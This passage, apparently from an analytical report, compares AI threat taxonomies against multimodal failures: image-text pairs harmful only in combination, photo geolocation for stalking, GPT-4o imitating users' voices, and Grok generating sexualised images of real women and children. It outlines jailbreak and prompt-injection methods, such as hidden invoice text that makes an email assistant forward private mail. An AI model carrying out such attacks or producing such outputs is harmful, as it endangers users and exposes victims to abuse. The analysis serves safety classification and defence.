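The developer could instead give each input a risk score and limit the total. This might stop only the dangerous one of these four pairs, but it would probably also stop a user who sends the same photograph and asks how to mix one of the products with water. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) states the general problem as $\text{Risk}(V,T) \neq \text{Risk}(V) + \text{Risk}(T)$, where $V$ is the visual input and $T$ is the text.

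Harmless pictures can also combine with each other to convey something harmful. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes three pictures that show scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Each is harmless, but together they suggest suicide by overdose. Outputs can combine in the same way, and *UnifiedAttack* (2026) tests models that generate text and images which do more harm together than separately.

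### How well do models judge pairs?

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced one of the first benchmarks for these failures, with 269 cases. One case pairs an image of the view from a rooftop with a request to encourage exploring new worlds. Together, they may mean that the user is thinking of jumping. Human judges rated the replies of 15 models to the 167 cases written by people. Thirteen replied safely less than half the time, and the best, GPT-4V, did so 53% of the time.

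Those models are now old, but small open models still do badly on the same cases. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested four of them and found that 47% to 70% of the replies were unsafe. Larger models were not reliably safer, since the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gave more unsafe replies than the 8-billion one. Xiao and colleagues used automated grading instead of human judges, so the scores from the two years are only roughly comparable.

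*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple, 2026) presents a much larger test that also shows how models handle each input alone. The test contains 8,187 pairs of real photographs and written queries. Annotators rated the image, the text and the pair separately as safe, borderline or unsafe. "Borderline" content, such as a question about the history of a genocide, deals with a harmful subject without harmful intent. Models then had to choose among the same three labels.

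Models chose the right label about 90% of the time when the image, the text and their combination were all unsafe, but only 20% to 55% of the time when the image and text were safe separately but unsafe together.

The second result is less reliable than it looks. Palaskar and colleagues report 126 comparisons between annotators for pairs of this kind, which implies only about 42 pairs in the dataset, with three annotators each. With so few, a score near 50% could be off by 15 percentage points in either direction. Models also got no credit for calling a dangerous pair "borderline", although a model that did so might still have replied with some caution.

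The scores for the whole dataset rest on many more pairs. These are the percentages of correct labels for four of the models:

| Model | Image alone | Text alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 79% | 51% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 69% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 70% | 75% | 61% |

All four did worse on pairs, but difficulty in combining the inputs may not explain the whole gap, because the pairs also include a larger share of borderline cases. These make up 40% of the pairs, compared with 23% of the images and 18% of the texts, and they are hard to label even in text alone, where one model labelled only 18% to 40% of them correctly.

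*CSR-Bench* has a better control. Liu, Shi and colleagues used a language model to rewrite each picture and question as a single sentence with the same meaning, then compared how models responded to the two versions. Twelve of the 13 models they compared behaved less safely when the picture was included, and the average drop across all 13 was about seven percentage points. In the full test of 16 models on the original picture-and-question pairs, Qwen3-VL 8B did best, responding safely 70% of the time, followed by Gemini 3 Pro at 67%.

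A model can get a high safety score by calling everything unsafe. This would earn full marks on *MSTS* (Röttger, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025), because all 400 of its pairs are dangerous. When Palaskar and colleagues tested GLM-4.1V on these pairs, it identified 99.5% of them as unsafe. On their own dataset, where two thirds of the pairs are not unsafe, it chose correctly between "safe" and "unsafe" only 41% of the time.

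Benchmarks can guard against this by including harmless pairs. *SafeRI* (2026) uses a benchmark of 1,960 pairs, half with a safe scene and half with an unsafe one. *CSR-Bench* includes harmless requests that look suspicious. Qwen3-VL 8B answered 63% of them, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 93%. Gemini's safety score is slightly lower, but it is arguably the better model for someone who wants help with cleaning products.

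### Why do models miss the danger?

Many multimodal models are built on language models that have already had safety training. If most of that training used text, a model might refuse a dangerous request in words but not the same request in a picture. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* suggests this is why open models scored worse than closed ones, but does not test the explanation.

In a pilot experiment by Xiao and colleagues, a model responded safely to 98% of requests when the text expressed the harm, but to only 53% when the image did. They then examined the internal activations of two models, keeping the image and the underlying intent the same and varying only whether the wording was openly harmful. Harmful wording moved the activations strongly towards refusal, while innocent wording did not, even though the rest of the meaning stayed much the same.

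Next they calculated the average difference between the activations for harmful text that a model refused and those for dangerous pairs that it answered. Adding this difference to the activations of Qwen3-VL 8B cut its unsafe replies on the 2024 benchmark from 47% to 25%. A version refined on about 500 examples cut them to 20% and raised the share of replies that were both safe and helpful from 38% to 70%. So the model could already produce safe replies to many of these pairs, but the pictures did not trigger them. This is good evidence that what models learn about safety from text carries over poorly to images, though only an experiment on training could show that the training data are the cause.

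The fall from 98% to 53% probably exaggerates the effect of the picture, because the text states the harm openly and the picture only implies it. When Liu, Shi and colleagues kept the meaning the same, the picture made a difference of only about seven points. Models also did poorly on the rewritten sentences. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, responded safely to about 63%. Implied danger seems difficult for models in any medium, and pictures make it somewhat harder.

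Separate filters are a different kind of explanation, because they are part of the system around the model. The safety filters of two commercial services rated about 95% of the inputs in the 2024 benchmark as safe. The filters weren't at fault, since the researchers had chosen inputs that were harmless alone. But the result confirms that real products can let through pairs that are harmful only in combination.

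A filter can miss the harm even when it receives every input at once. Lv and colleagues tested sets of pictures that were harmless separately but harmful together, and merged each set into one image for moderation services that accept only one at a time. OpenAI's service caught 16% of the harmful sets, and Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta, caught 6%.

General-purpose models did far better on the same test. GPT-5.4 caught 76% of the harmful sets, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 86% and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 94%, although Claude also flagged a third of the harmless sets. The test may overstate the performance of all three, because Lv and colleagues accepted an automatic label whenever these same models agreed on it. A much smaller model that they trained for the task caught 92% of the harmful sets and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, so a developer may not need a large model to check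 inputs together. But its training and test cases came from the same dataset, so it might do worse on other material.

That leaves weak joint reasoning, for which Palaskar and colleagues have the most direct evidence. In 34% of the errors on image-text pairs, the model had labelled both the image and the text correctly. In the rest, it had misjudged at least one of them.

Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe replies and found two patterns. In 37%, the reply took no account of the risky detail in the picture. In the other 63%, the reply addressed the detail but raised no safety concern. For example, one reply correctly identified an object as a firearm and then gave advice on swapping its parts. Better image recognition would help only with the first pattern. In the cleaning products example, the first pattern would be a reply that overlooks the acid on one label, and the second would be a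 reply that names both products correctly and still gives the amounts.

Telling a model to reason in steps also has limited value. Palaskar and colleagues instructed models to describe the image, summarise the text and then consider the two together. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51% to 57%, but the stronger models' accuracy hardly changed.

### The same photograph from two users

Two people could send the photograph of the cleaning products with the same question for different reasons. One wants to make chlorine gas. He expects a refusal if he asks for it by name, so he writes "these" and relies on the photograph to show which products he means. The other wants to clean a bathroom. The model gives both the same answer, with an amount for each product and no warning.

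| Scheme | Malicious user | Innocent user |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Prompt injection (.018), under misuse violations (.04) | Outside the taxonomy |
| OWASP (2026 edition) | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Misinformation (LLM07, formerly LLM09) |
| ATLAS | LLM Jailbreak (T0054) | No entry |

The labels for the malicious user are reasonable if the model would have refused a plain request, because he has then got round a restriction. That is what NIST means by misuse enablement and what most people mean by a jailbreak. The labels fit less well if the model would have answered the plain request too, because he hasn't got round anything.

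The innocent user isn't attacking anything, so her case falls outside both NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS. OWASP's Misinformation entry covers it, because the answer is incomplete and credible enough for her to act on. But the label could mislead a developer into checking the facts one by one, which would find no error if each amount is correct for that product alone.

An analyst who has only the record of the conversation can't tell which of the two columns applies, because the inputs and the output are identical in both cases. Two careful analysts could file the same conversation differently, depending on what they assume about the user. Neither label records that the question and the photograph were each harmless alone, which a developer needs to know to add a check that evaluates them together.

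The user's intention affects what the model should say. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* describes a system that asks whether the user wants to use one of the household cleaners or mix them, and warns that mixing can be extremely hazardous. If the user replies that she wants only one, the system gives instructions for that product. This works well for an innocent user. A malicious user can lie, and the warning confirms that his products are dangerous together, but he learns little because such warnings about household cleaners are so common. With a rarer material, a refusal might be better.

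Benchmarks also differ in the kind of user they assume. *When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) covers everyday life, using real photographs and questions whose risk can't reasonably be inferred from the text alone. It compares each reply with a written safety warning, which is the help an innocent user needs. *CSR-Bench* separately scores hazards concealed by a harmless-looking question and cases where the model should withhold instructions that would help someone cause harm. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% on the first kind but only 41% on the second. Fifteen of the 16 models scored higher on the first kind.

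The categories don't match the two users exactly, because some of the concealed hazards also involve unsafe intentions. Still, the scores suggest that a model may protect the innocent user fairly well and the malicious user's victims much less well. The existing schemes' distinction between attacks and accidents is therefore worth keeping, even though it doesn't cover harm that arises only when inputs are combined.

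### Should a threat taxonomy record causes?

One reply to this criticism is that a threat taxonomy describes what attackers want and do, and that the reasons an attack works belong elsewhere. Jain and colleagues take this approach in their survey, sorting attacks by the attacker's main objective and then, in a separate analysis, linking the groups to weaknesses in the models, including failures in how modalities interact. Conventional security similarly catalogues weaknesses in CWE and attackers' methods in ATT&CK.

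The reply is convincing when applied to the explanations researchers have proposed. The evidence for each is incomplete, and several may apply to the same failure. Two analysts would rarely have grounds to agree that a failure belonged in a category like "safety training mostly in text", and an outside investigator usually can't find out how a company trained its model.

"Harmful only in combination" describes the event, and an investigator can test it without a theory of the cause. If the inputs were a question and a photograph, she can send the question alone, then the photograph with a neutral question, and repeat each test several times because a model's answers vary. If the dangerous reply appears only when both original inputs are present, the failure depends on the combination. She could record the result in a field beside the category, like the medium of an attack.

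Benchmark researchers already record such cases. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) has a separate category, "Composite-Unsafe", for a safe image and a safe text that are harmful together. *VLSU* records the same information through three ratings for each pair.

People also seem able to agree on whether a combination of safe parts is harmful. Palaskar and colleagues found that two annotators gave the same rating to 83% of the unsafe pairs whose parts were both safe, close to the 87% for the whole dataset. The annotators were experienced and had detailed guidelines, so people who report incidents would probably agree less often.

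Leaving causes to a separate analysis also works only if that analysis covers every case. Jain and colleagues' survey excludes failures without an adversary, so it could explain how the malicious user got his answer but would not cover the innocent user's identical conversation.

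## What if there is no attacker, or the model has an ability nobody planned for?

The user who asked about mixing two cleaning products got a dangerous answer without attacking the model. Some other failures have no attacker because the model does something its developers never intended, such as copying the voice of the person talking to it. In others, a user means harm but has no safeguard to get past, because the model does what they ask.

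### When is an ability "emergent"?

Researchers often call an unplanned ability emergent, but they disagree about the word. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) reported abilities that were absent in small models and appeared suddenly above a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning as an example. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jumps could come from the scoring, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. For example, suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 11% and then to 60%.

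Later work only partly supports Schaeffer and colleagues. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, because researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some abilities appeared once a model's error in predicting its training text fell below a threshold, whichever kind of metric they used.

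Someone designing a taxonomy can mostly ignore this dispute. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that other studies use "emergent" just for abilities that a model was not explicitly trained to have, and this is the sense that matters for a taxonomy. An ability that develops gradually can still be unexpected, and the taxonomy may then lack a category for the harm it causes.

### Where was this photograph taken?

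General-purpose models can now often work out where an ordinary photograph was taken, which used to require a purpose-built model or a skilled person. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested two such models on 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything else that directly gave away the place. They had each model list visual clues, then narrow down the location step by step. Gemini 3 Flash came within one kilometre for 26% of the photographs and within 25 kilometres for 58%. GPT-5-mini did so for 17% and 48%.

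Those figures come from a procedure designed to get the best performance from the models, so a casual user might do worse. Accuracy also depends heavily on the type of photograph. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) compared 25 models and found that they did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling social media posts.

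Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, took 500 photographs in California and tested whether models could locate them to within 1,850 feet (564 metres), which the state's privacy law counts as "precise". Models built for step-by-step reasoning did so on their first guess 11.6% of the time on average. With three guesses, GPT-5 reached 22%. The Claude models often gave no usable address, but the other reasoning models were about twice as accurate as 268 non-experts recruited online. The guesses were worse for private homes than for people photographed elsewhere, so the averages overstate how often a stranger could find someone's house.

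Geolocation was an unplanned ability in these models, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, but developers knew about it before NIST published its taxonomy in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that outside testers examined geolocation before that model's release. If the taxonomy has no obvious place for the ability, the reason is more likely the taxonomy's scope than the ability being unknown.

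### Is it a privacy attack if nothing is breached?

Security researchers do call this an attack. In *GeoCloak* (2026), for instance, the adversary can only question a model about a publicly shared photograph, without access to the victim's device or private metadata. The attack succeeds if the model correctly names the city or a smaller area.

One objection is that nobody has broken into anything, and people could work out someone's location from a photo without AI. In a widely reported 2019 case, a stalker located a Japanese celebrity partly from reflections in her eyes in a selfie. When Luo and colleagues staged similar photographs with reflective surfaces, the models' first guess was within the legal radius only 3.5% of the time.

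But someone who posts a selfie to show a haircut hasn't chosen to publish her address, even if the background contains enough clues to work it out. Cost also matters, because few people would have hired an expert to check a thousand photographs. Shi and colleagues spent about 17 cents per photograph with Gemini, so a stalker or fraudster could check that many for around $170.

A stalker who gives a model a picture to find out where someone is is probably attacking that person's privacy with the model's help, not attacking the model. NIST's privacy entries for generative AI cover information that a system already holds or can reach, but here the model didn't have the victim's location and inferred it from the picture.

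Whether NIST's taxonomy covers a failure can depend on the developer's rules. A model that understands speech might also recognise who is speaking, so OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by voice. The share of such requests it correctly refused rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. A user who tricks the model into naming the speaker is getting round a restriction, which NIST calls misuse enablement. If OpenAI had never made the rule, the same user could have learned the name by asking, and the taxonomy would not have covered it.

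The same applies to geolocation. In NIST's terms, a stalker who uses a model to locate a victim has carried out an attack only if the stalker had to get past a refusal. The victim is just as exposed when the model answers straight away.

OWASP's Sensitive Information Disclosure fits less closely, but it doesn't depend on a refusal. In ATLAS, an analyst could record the search as reconnaissance if it prepares for a further attack, such as a phishing message that mentions the victim's neighbourhood. If a stalker only wants to go to the victim's home, there are no further steps to record in ATLAS.

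### A voice nobody asked for

While testing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI found that the model occasionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI called these instances rare but gave no rate, and it didn't explain the cause. One possible cause is that the same neural network processes incoming sound and produces the reply, so the user's voice is part of the input it continues.

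OpenAI trained the model to use a few preset voices recorded with actors. It also added a classifier that checks the voice during each reply and cuts the reply off if the voice doesn't match. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% to 5% of its alarms were false. OpenAI still described unintentional imitation as a weakness of the model, which the classifier is meant to contain.

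Later documents make the problem look smaller, though they don't measure it directly. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers newer voice models that can listen and speak at the same time. Testers tried these models without the surrounding safeguards and found their behaviour on voice cloning and impersonation "policy-compliant by default". This is encouraging because GPT-4o needed a separate classifier. But OpenAI doesn't distinguish between requested and unrequested imitation. A model could refuse every request to copy a voice and still occasionally imitate the user's voice without being asked.

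Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026) describes a related problem in a speech translator, whose voice may shift after a long pause, change gender, or get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession. Google treats this as a matter of quality and measures "voice drift" as part of how natural the speech sounds. That is reasonable for most conversations, but in a translated business meeting, a stuck voice could lead a listener to attribute one person's promise to another.

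None of the three main schemes has a good label for an unrequested imitation. It has no adversary, so it falls outside NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS. An analyst could file it under OWASP's Misinformation because a copied voice misleads people, but the words may be accurate.

If a fraudster uploaded a recording of someone's voice and tricked the model into speaking in it, NIST and ATLAS would both have labels for the result. OpenAI puts this attack and the accidental imitation under one heading, "unauthorized voice generation". That makes sense for an engineer, because the classifier only checks whether the output uses an approved voice, not why the model used a different one.

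### What people made with Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to alter photographs of real women and children. Grok had an account on X, so a user could reply to someone's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the result publicly. Many users asked it to remove clothing or put the person in a bikini. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, whose company owned both Grok and X, posted a Grok-generated image of himself in a bikini.

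Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported in the New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Two organisations estimated how many were sexualised:

| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 posted on 1–7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January |
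| Method | Two AI models, with some results checked by hand | A statistical model, extrapolating from the sample |
| Who was counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Sexualised share | At least 41% | About 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | Just over 3 million |

The totals differ partly because the newspaper counted only women and aimed for a conservative figure. The Center, a campaign group that Musk has sued over earlier research, also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, so its 3 million includes many images that are far from pornographic. Both estimates are in the millions.

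The Center also estimated that Grok made more than 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. It extrapolated this figure from 101 such images in its sample. With sampling error alone, the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more uncertainty.

Nobody has established how many of the adults consented. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center cautioned that it had not analysed the prompts or original photographs, or determined consent. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves. Other adults pictured clearly had not consented, including a woman who told Grok to delete a sexualised image of her because she hadn't given permission.

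On 8 January, X restricted image generation to users who paid for certain features. The following week, it said it would stop Grok's account on X from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website.

### Did anyone get round a restriction?

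Most of the images of adults seem to fall outside NIST's category of misuse enablement, however much harm they did, because that category requires a restriction to get round. Before the middle of January, a user could type a plain request and Grok would produce the image. X's first limit concerned payment rather than content.

After X tightened the rule, a coded request that still produced a bikini would count as circumvention, but a plain request for a leotard would not. It is less clear whether a user who made the original request on Grok's website instead would be circumventing the rule, since she would avoid the restriction without defeating it.

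Images of children are harder to classify because the company said it had safeguards. Musk wrote that Grok was programmed to refuse illegal requests and made images "only according to user requests" (Deccan Herald, 2026). He also said he knew of no naked images of minors. Etyang (2026), in *Elon Musk denies claims Grok generated illegal child sexual content*, reports that Musk also said adversarial prompting or "hacking" could sometimes produce unexpected results, and that the company fixed these immediately. If users did trick Grok into making some of these images, those cases are misuse enablement.

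Vergnolle (2026) instead argues, in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, that the guardrails "were removed, or never built", and cites a legal complaint alleging that the company lacked industry-standard protections. Her article is commentary and the complaint's claims are allegations, so neither settles the matter. But it is hard to attribute tens of thousands of images of children in 11 days mainly to hacking when users were getting millions of similar images of adults just by asking. The prompts used to make the images of children would show whether hacking was the main cause.

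If X's terms of use also counted as a restriction, the label would no longer show whether Grok had a technical safeguard, which is what a developer most needs to know. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that X warned that prompting Grok for child abuse material could lead to suspension and legal consequences. If those terms counted, every user who made such an image would have got round a restriction, even if Grok had no technical safeguard.

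A definition based on the owner's restrictions also makes less careful companies look better in any count of attacks, because a system with fewer restrictions can have fewer misuse violations. For example, a company that blocks undressing requests but fails once in a thousand attempts will have attacks to report, while a company that blocks nothing will have none.

OWASP's broader definition of prompt injection doesn't solve this, because it depends on what the developer intended, and people disagree about whether xAI intended Grok to make such images. ATLAS's Generate Deepfakes technique fits better because it applies whether or not the tool was meant to refuse.

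### Sorting by harm or by cause

Harm-based schemes start from the person affected. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of reported AI incidents. Its *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) classes the case as an incident because the images directly harmed people's rights and dignity. The classification didn't depend on whether users had circumvented any safeguards.

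Harm can also be hard to establish. The entry, whose text is marked as AI-generated, calls all of the roughly 3 million images non-consensual, but the estimate behind that number could not show whether they were. Analysts need information about prompts to sort by attack and about consent to sort by harm, but neither was available for most of the images.

Other schemes classify risks by cause. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks drawn from many earlier lists, classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused it, whether intentionally, and whether before or after deployment. It separately sorts risks by subject, with headings such as privacy and security, misinformation, and malicious actors.

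*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) combines attacks and accidents in one list of nine domains. "Misuse" includes making deepfakes as well as jailbreaking, so it covers cases where nobody bypasses a restriction. "Unreliable Outputs" covers failures without outside manipulation. "Privacy" includes inferring sensitive information from what users enter, so it fits geolocation better than NIST's entries do.

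These are the most plausible labels for the three cases:

| Scheme | Stalker locates a photograph | Assistant copies its user's voice | Users get sexualised images by plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | None, unless he gets past a refusal | Outside the taxonomy | None |
| OWASP | Sensitive Information Disclosure, loosely | Misinformation, at a stretch | No good fit |
| ATLAS | Reconnaissance, if it prepares another attack | No entry | Generate Deepfakes |
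| MIT, by cause | Human, intentional, after deployment | AI, unintentional, before or after deployment | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Huwyler | Privacy | Unreliable Outputs | Misuse |

The broader schemes cover every case, but their labels are less useful for deciding what to do. MIT's three answers are the same for the stalker and the Grok users, although a developer would need different safeguards for each. The repository's subject headings help with this, as long as an analyst records them along with the three answers.

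The Grok case also shows that one event can have more than one cause. The users who asked for the images acted on purpose after deployment. If Vergnolle is right, people at the company had also decided earlier to do without safeguards, which is a human cause before deployment. An analyst who may give only one answer to each question has to pick one of these causes, and that choice strongly influences who gets blamed.

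Huwyler tested his scheme on 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025 and classified all of them, putting 81 under Misuse and 36 under Unreliable Outputs. Full coverage is easier with nine broad domains, especially when their designer does the sorting, so the result is little evidence of whether two people would classify the incidents the same way. But if his labels are roughly right, more than a quarter of the incidents involved a model going wrong with nobody manipulating it, and a scheme limited to adversaries would not have covered them.

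### Should security taxonomies stay with adversaries?

Vassilev and colleagues leave accidents out of NIST's taxonomy without arguing for that boundary, but there are good arguments to be made.

Attacks differ from accidents because an attacker adapts. Suppose a voice assistant copies its user's voice in one conversation out of 10,000. If this happens at random, a developer can estimate the harm by multiplying that rate by the number of conversations. But a fraudster who finds out what triggers the copying can cause it every time, and will look for another trigger when the developer removes the first. The developer can therefore learn a lot about accidental copying from tests on ordinary conversations, but very little about what a fraudster could do.

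Attacks and accidents also call for different responses. A company can suspend an attacker's account, call the police or keep the details of a weakness secret until it has a fix. None of this helps with a translator that gets stuck on one voice. If NIST extended its five axes to accidents, three would be empty, because an accident has no attacker with goals, capabilities or knowledge.

People who are harmed have less reason to care whether there was an attack. A woman who finds a sexualised picture of herself online is no better off if the user typed a plain request than if he used an elaborate jailbreak. Regulators often ask what the company did to prevent the harm. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns whether X adequately assessed the risk of illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child abuse material, and took proportionate measures to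 keep people from encountering it. Those duties don't depend on whether anyone hacked Grok. Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened the case on 12 January and was still investigating in October.

Thinking mainly about adversaries can also leave a company unprepared for ordinary use. Vergnolle found that X's annual risk reports for the EU never assessed Grok as a risk. One of them called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread as low risk because X considered its controls adequate. We can't know whether a broader view would have changed X's decisions. But controls aimed at people who hide what they are doing do little to stop a chatbot that makes such images on request and posts them from its own account.

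If only attacks count as security failures, companies also have an incentive to choose the label that makes them look less negligent. A company may describe a missing safeguard as an attack by its users, or an attack as an unpredictable error. Musk's comments about hacking and X's warnings to users both moved attention from Grok's design to other people's behaviour. Those statements could still be true, but the incentive is a reason not to let a company's description decide how a failure is classified.

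On balance, security taxonomies should stay focused on adversaries, because attacks need different tests and responses from other failures. But they should not be the first step in sorting failures, because an analyst would often have to decide whether there was an attack before anyone knows. It would be better to describe the harmful output first, then record intent as "deliberate", "accidental" or "unknown", and add an attack label only where the evidence supports one.

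The Grok images show the need for one more field, recording whether a safeguard was absent, failed on an ordinary request, or was deliberately circumvented. Only deliberate circumvention is misuse enablement. Without this field, a company that built no safeguards looks safer than one whose safeguards people occasionally defeat.

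## Do newer schemes classify these failures better?

Some newer schemes cover failures that NIST and MITRE leave out, and one has separate entries for images, audio and video. Three of them differ mainly in how they group threats. Cisco's framework, by Chang, Saade and colleagues, gives multimodal attacks their own categories. The survey by Jain and colleagues groups attacks by what the attacker compromises. Huwyler designed his taxonomy to help companies connect threats to costs and regulation.

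### Cisco: separate entries for images and sound

Cisco's framework is a tree with 19 objectives at the top, which Chang and colleagues define as attackers' goals. Below these are 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. The subtechniques include the framework's 25 kinds of harmful content, from hate speech to unauthorised medical advice.

Entries that mention media or modalities appear under three objectives:

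| Objective | Subtechniques |
|---|---|
| Goal Hijacking (OB-001) | Image-Text Injection, Image Manipulation, Audio Command Injection, Video Overlay Manipulation |
| Cyber-Physical / Sensor Attacks (OB-017) | Sensor Spoofing: Action Signals (audio, visual) |
| Multi-Modal / Cross-Modal Risks (OB-019) | Contradictory Inputs Attack, Modality Skewing, Convergence Payload Injection, Chained Payload Execution |

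This detail separates the two versions of the invoice that makes an email assistant forward private mail. The version with pale hidden text would probably be classified as Image-Text Injection, and the one with an optimised perturbation as Image Manipulation. A developer who sees the second label knows that extracting words from the image may not help against the attack.

Other cases are harder to place in the tree. An ultrasonic command could be Audio Command Injection or Sensor Spoofing, so anyone counting attacks through sound has to check both. None of the five jailbreak subtechniques mentions a medium, so an analyst classifying a picture that jailbreaks a model has to choose between recording the attacker's purpose, under Jailbreak, and the medium, under Image Manipulation.

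OB-019 is also an odd objective, because "cross-modal risk" describes a means of attack rather than an attacker's goal. Stealing mail by combining a picture with a sentence would therefore belong under both OB-019 and Data Privacy Violations (OB-008), which does describe a goal. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that many techniques serve several objectives, but their tree shows only one for each.

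For harmful content, they take the opposite approach to modality and use the same 25 kinds for every medium. They note that only detection differs, since detecting hateful words in a picture takes different tools from detecting typed ones. The same reasoning applies to attacks, and using it there would have avoided most of the overlaps.

Chang and colleagues' content list also includes harmful outputs that nobody obtained by an attack, so Grok's sexualised images fit a category whether or not users got past a safeguard. The privacy category covers information that a model infers, which includes a stalker's use of a model to work out where a photograph was taken. But the assistant that copies its user's voice without being asked still has no obvious place. The nearest entry, Masquerading, is about adversaries who assume false identities.

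Cisco's labels may not be very stable. Technique 1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the report's main text but "Goal Manipulation" in the appendix. Chang and colleagues also plan to keep updating the taxonomy as threats change, so a record that cites it needs a date.

### Jain and colleagues: what did the attack compromise?

Jain and colleagues use four families of attack:

- **Integrity:** the model misperceives its input or gives wrong answers, without necessarily breaking any safety rule.
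- **Safety and jailbreak:** the model produces content that its safety measures should block.
- **Control and injection:** the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's or developer's.
- **Poisoning and backdoor:** someone plants a weakness during training or later adaptation, and it takes effect after deployment.

Classifying attacks by their effect helps with the dispute over whether an altered picture is evasion or injection. If the perturbation makes the assistant forward private mail, the attack belongs to control and injection. If it makes the assistant read £500 as £50, the attack belongs to integrity. The analyst needs to know what went wrong, but doesn't have to decide whether a pattern of pixels counts as a prompt.

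Jain and colleagues assign each attack to one family according to its main objective. Only one of the 65 works they tabulated needed two families, because it used a backdoor planted in training to produce a jailbreak. This suggests that the families rarely overlap, although Jain and colleagues both designed them and did the sorting.

Some of their examples are harder to place than that figure suggests. They discuss inaudible commands under integrity, as signal perturbation. But if such a command makes a voice assistant send an email, the attacker has taken control of the assistant. They also list under control and injection an image that can "jailbreak" a large population of agents. Both choices are defensible, but another analyst could easily choose differently.

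Newer schemes don't sort attacks by modality at the top level, so that related attacks stay together, but they do use modality one level down. They divide jailbreaks into those that use a single modality, those that combine several, and universal triggers that work with many different requests.

The malicious user's request for instructions on mixing two photographed cleaning products therefore has a precise label, "multimodal composite jailbreak". There is no equivalent label for a prompt injection split between a picture and a sentence, because the control family has different subdivisions. The jailbreak subdivisions also overlap, since one of the universal triggers in the survey combines an optimised image with optimised text.

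### Huwyler: what would it cost?

Huwyler sorts 53 threats into nine domains: Misuse, Poisoning, Privacy, Adversarial, Biases, Unreliable Outputs, Drift (a model getting worse as the world changes), Supply Chain and IP Threat. He links each domain to losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability, to legal costs, or to damage to reputation. He wants companies to estimate how often each threat will occur and how much it will cost, then use simulations to decide how much money to set aside.

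This scheme makes almost no use of modality, except in a few names such as "Adversarial Patch/Image". It puts prompt injection under Misuse and altered images under Adversarial, so the two versions of the invoice belong to different domains, even though the company would lose the same amount from either.

The scheme was built to estimate costs, but a company that works domain by domain would split the risk of one theft between two estimates. It might also underestimate the risk of the optimised version, because Huwyler describes adversarial threats as less relevant to ordinary business analytics than to sectors such as self-driving cars. He describes the impact of misuse as mainly legal and reputational, whereas stolen mail is primarily a loss of confidentiality.

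Failures without an attacker fit his scheme better. Unreliable Outputs includes "unsafe content generation", which describes the answer to the innocent user who asked about the cleaning products.

These are the most plausible labels for four of the cases:

| Case | Cisco | Jain and colleagues | Huwyler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice with pale hidden text | Indirect Prompt Injection, Image-Text Injection | Control and injection | Misuse |
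| Invoice with an optimised perturbation | Indirect Prompt Injection, Image Manipulation | Control and injection | Adversarial |
| Cleaning products, malicious user | Jailbreak, perhaps Convergence Payload Injection | Safety and jailbreak | Misuse |
| Cleaning products, innocent user | Harmful Content | Outside the survey | Unreliable Outputs |

Cisco and Huwyler do better than NIST and ATLAS on coverage. The survey does best on exclusivity, partly because it leaves accidents out. None of the three gives the two cleaning-product cases a shared label showing that they involved the same inputs and answer.

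### Category or facet?

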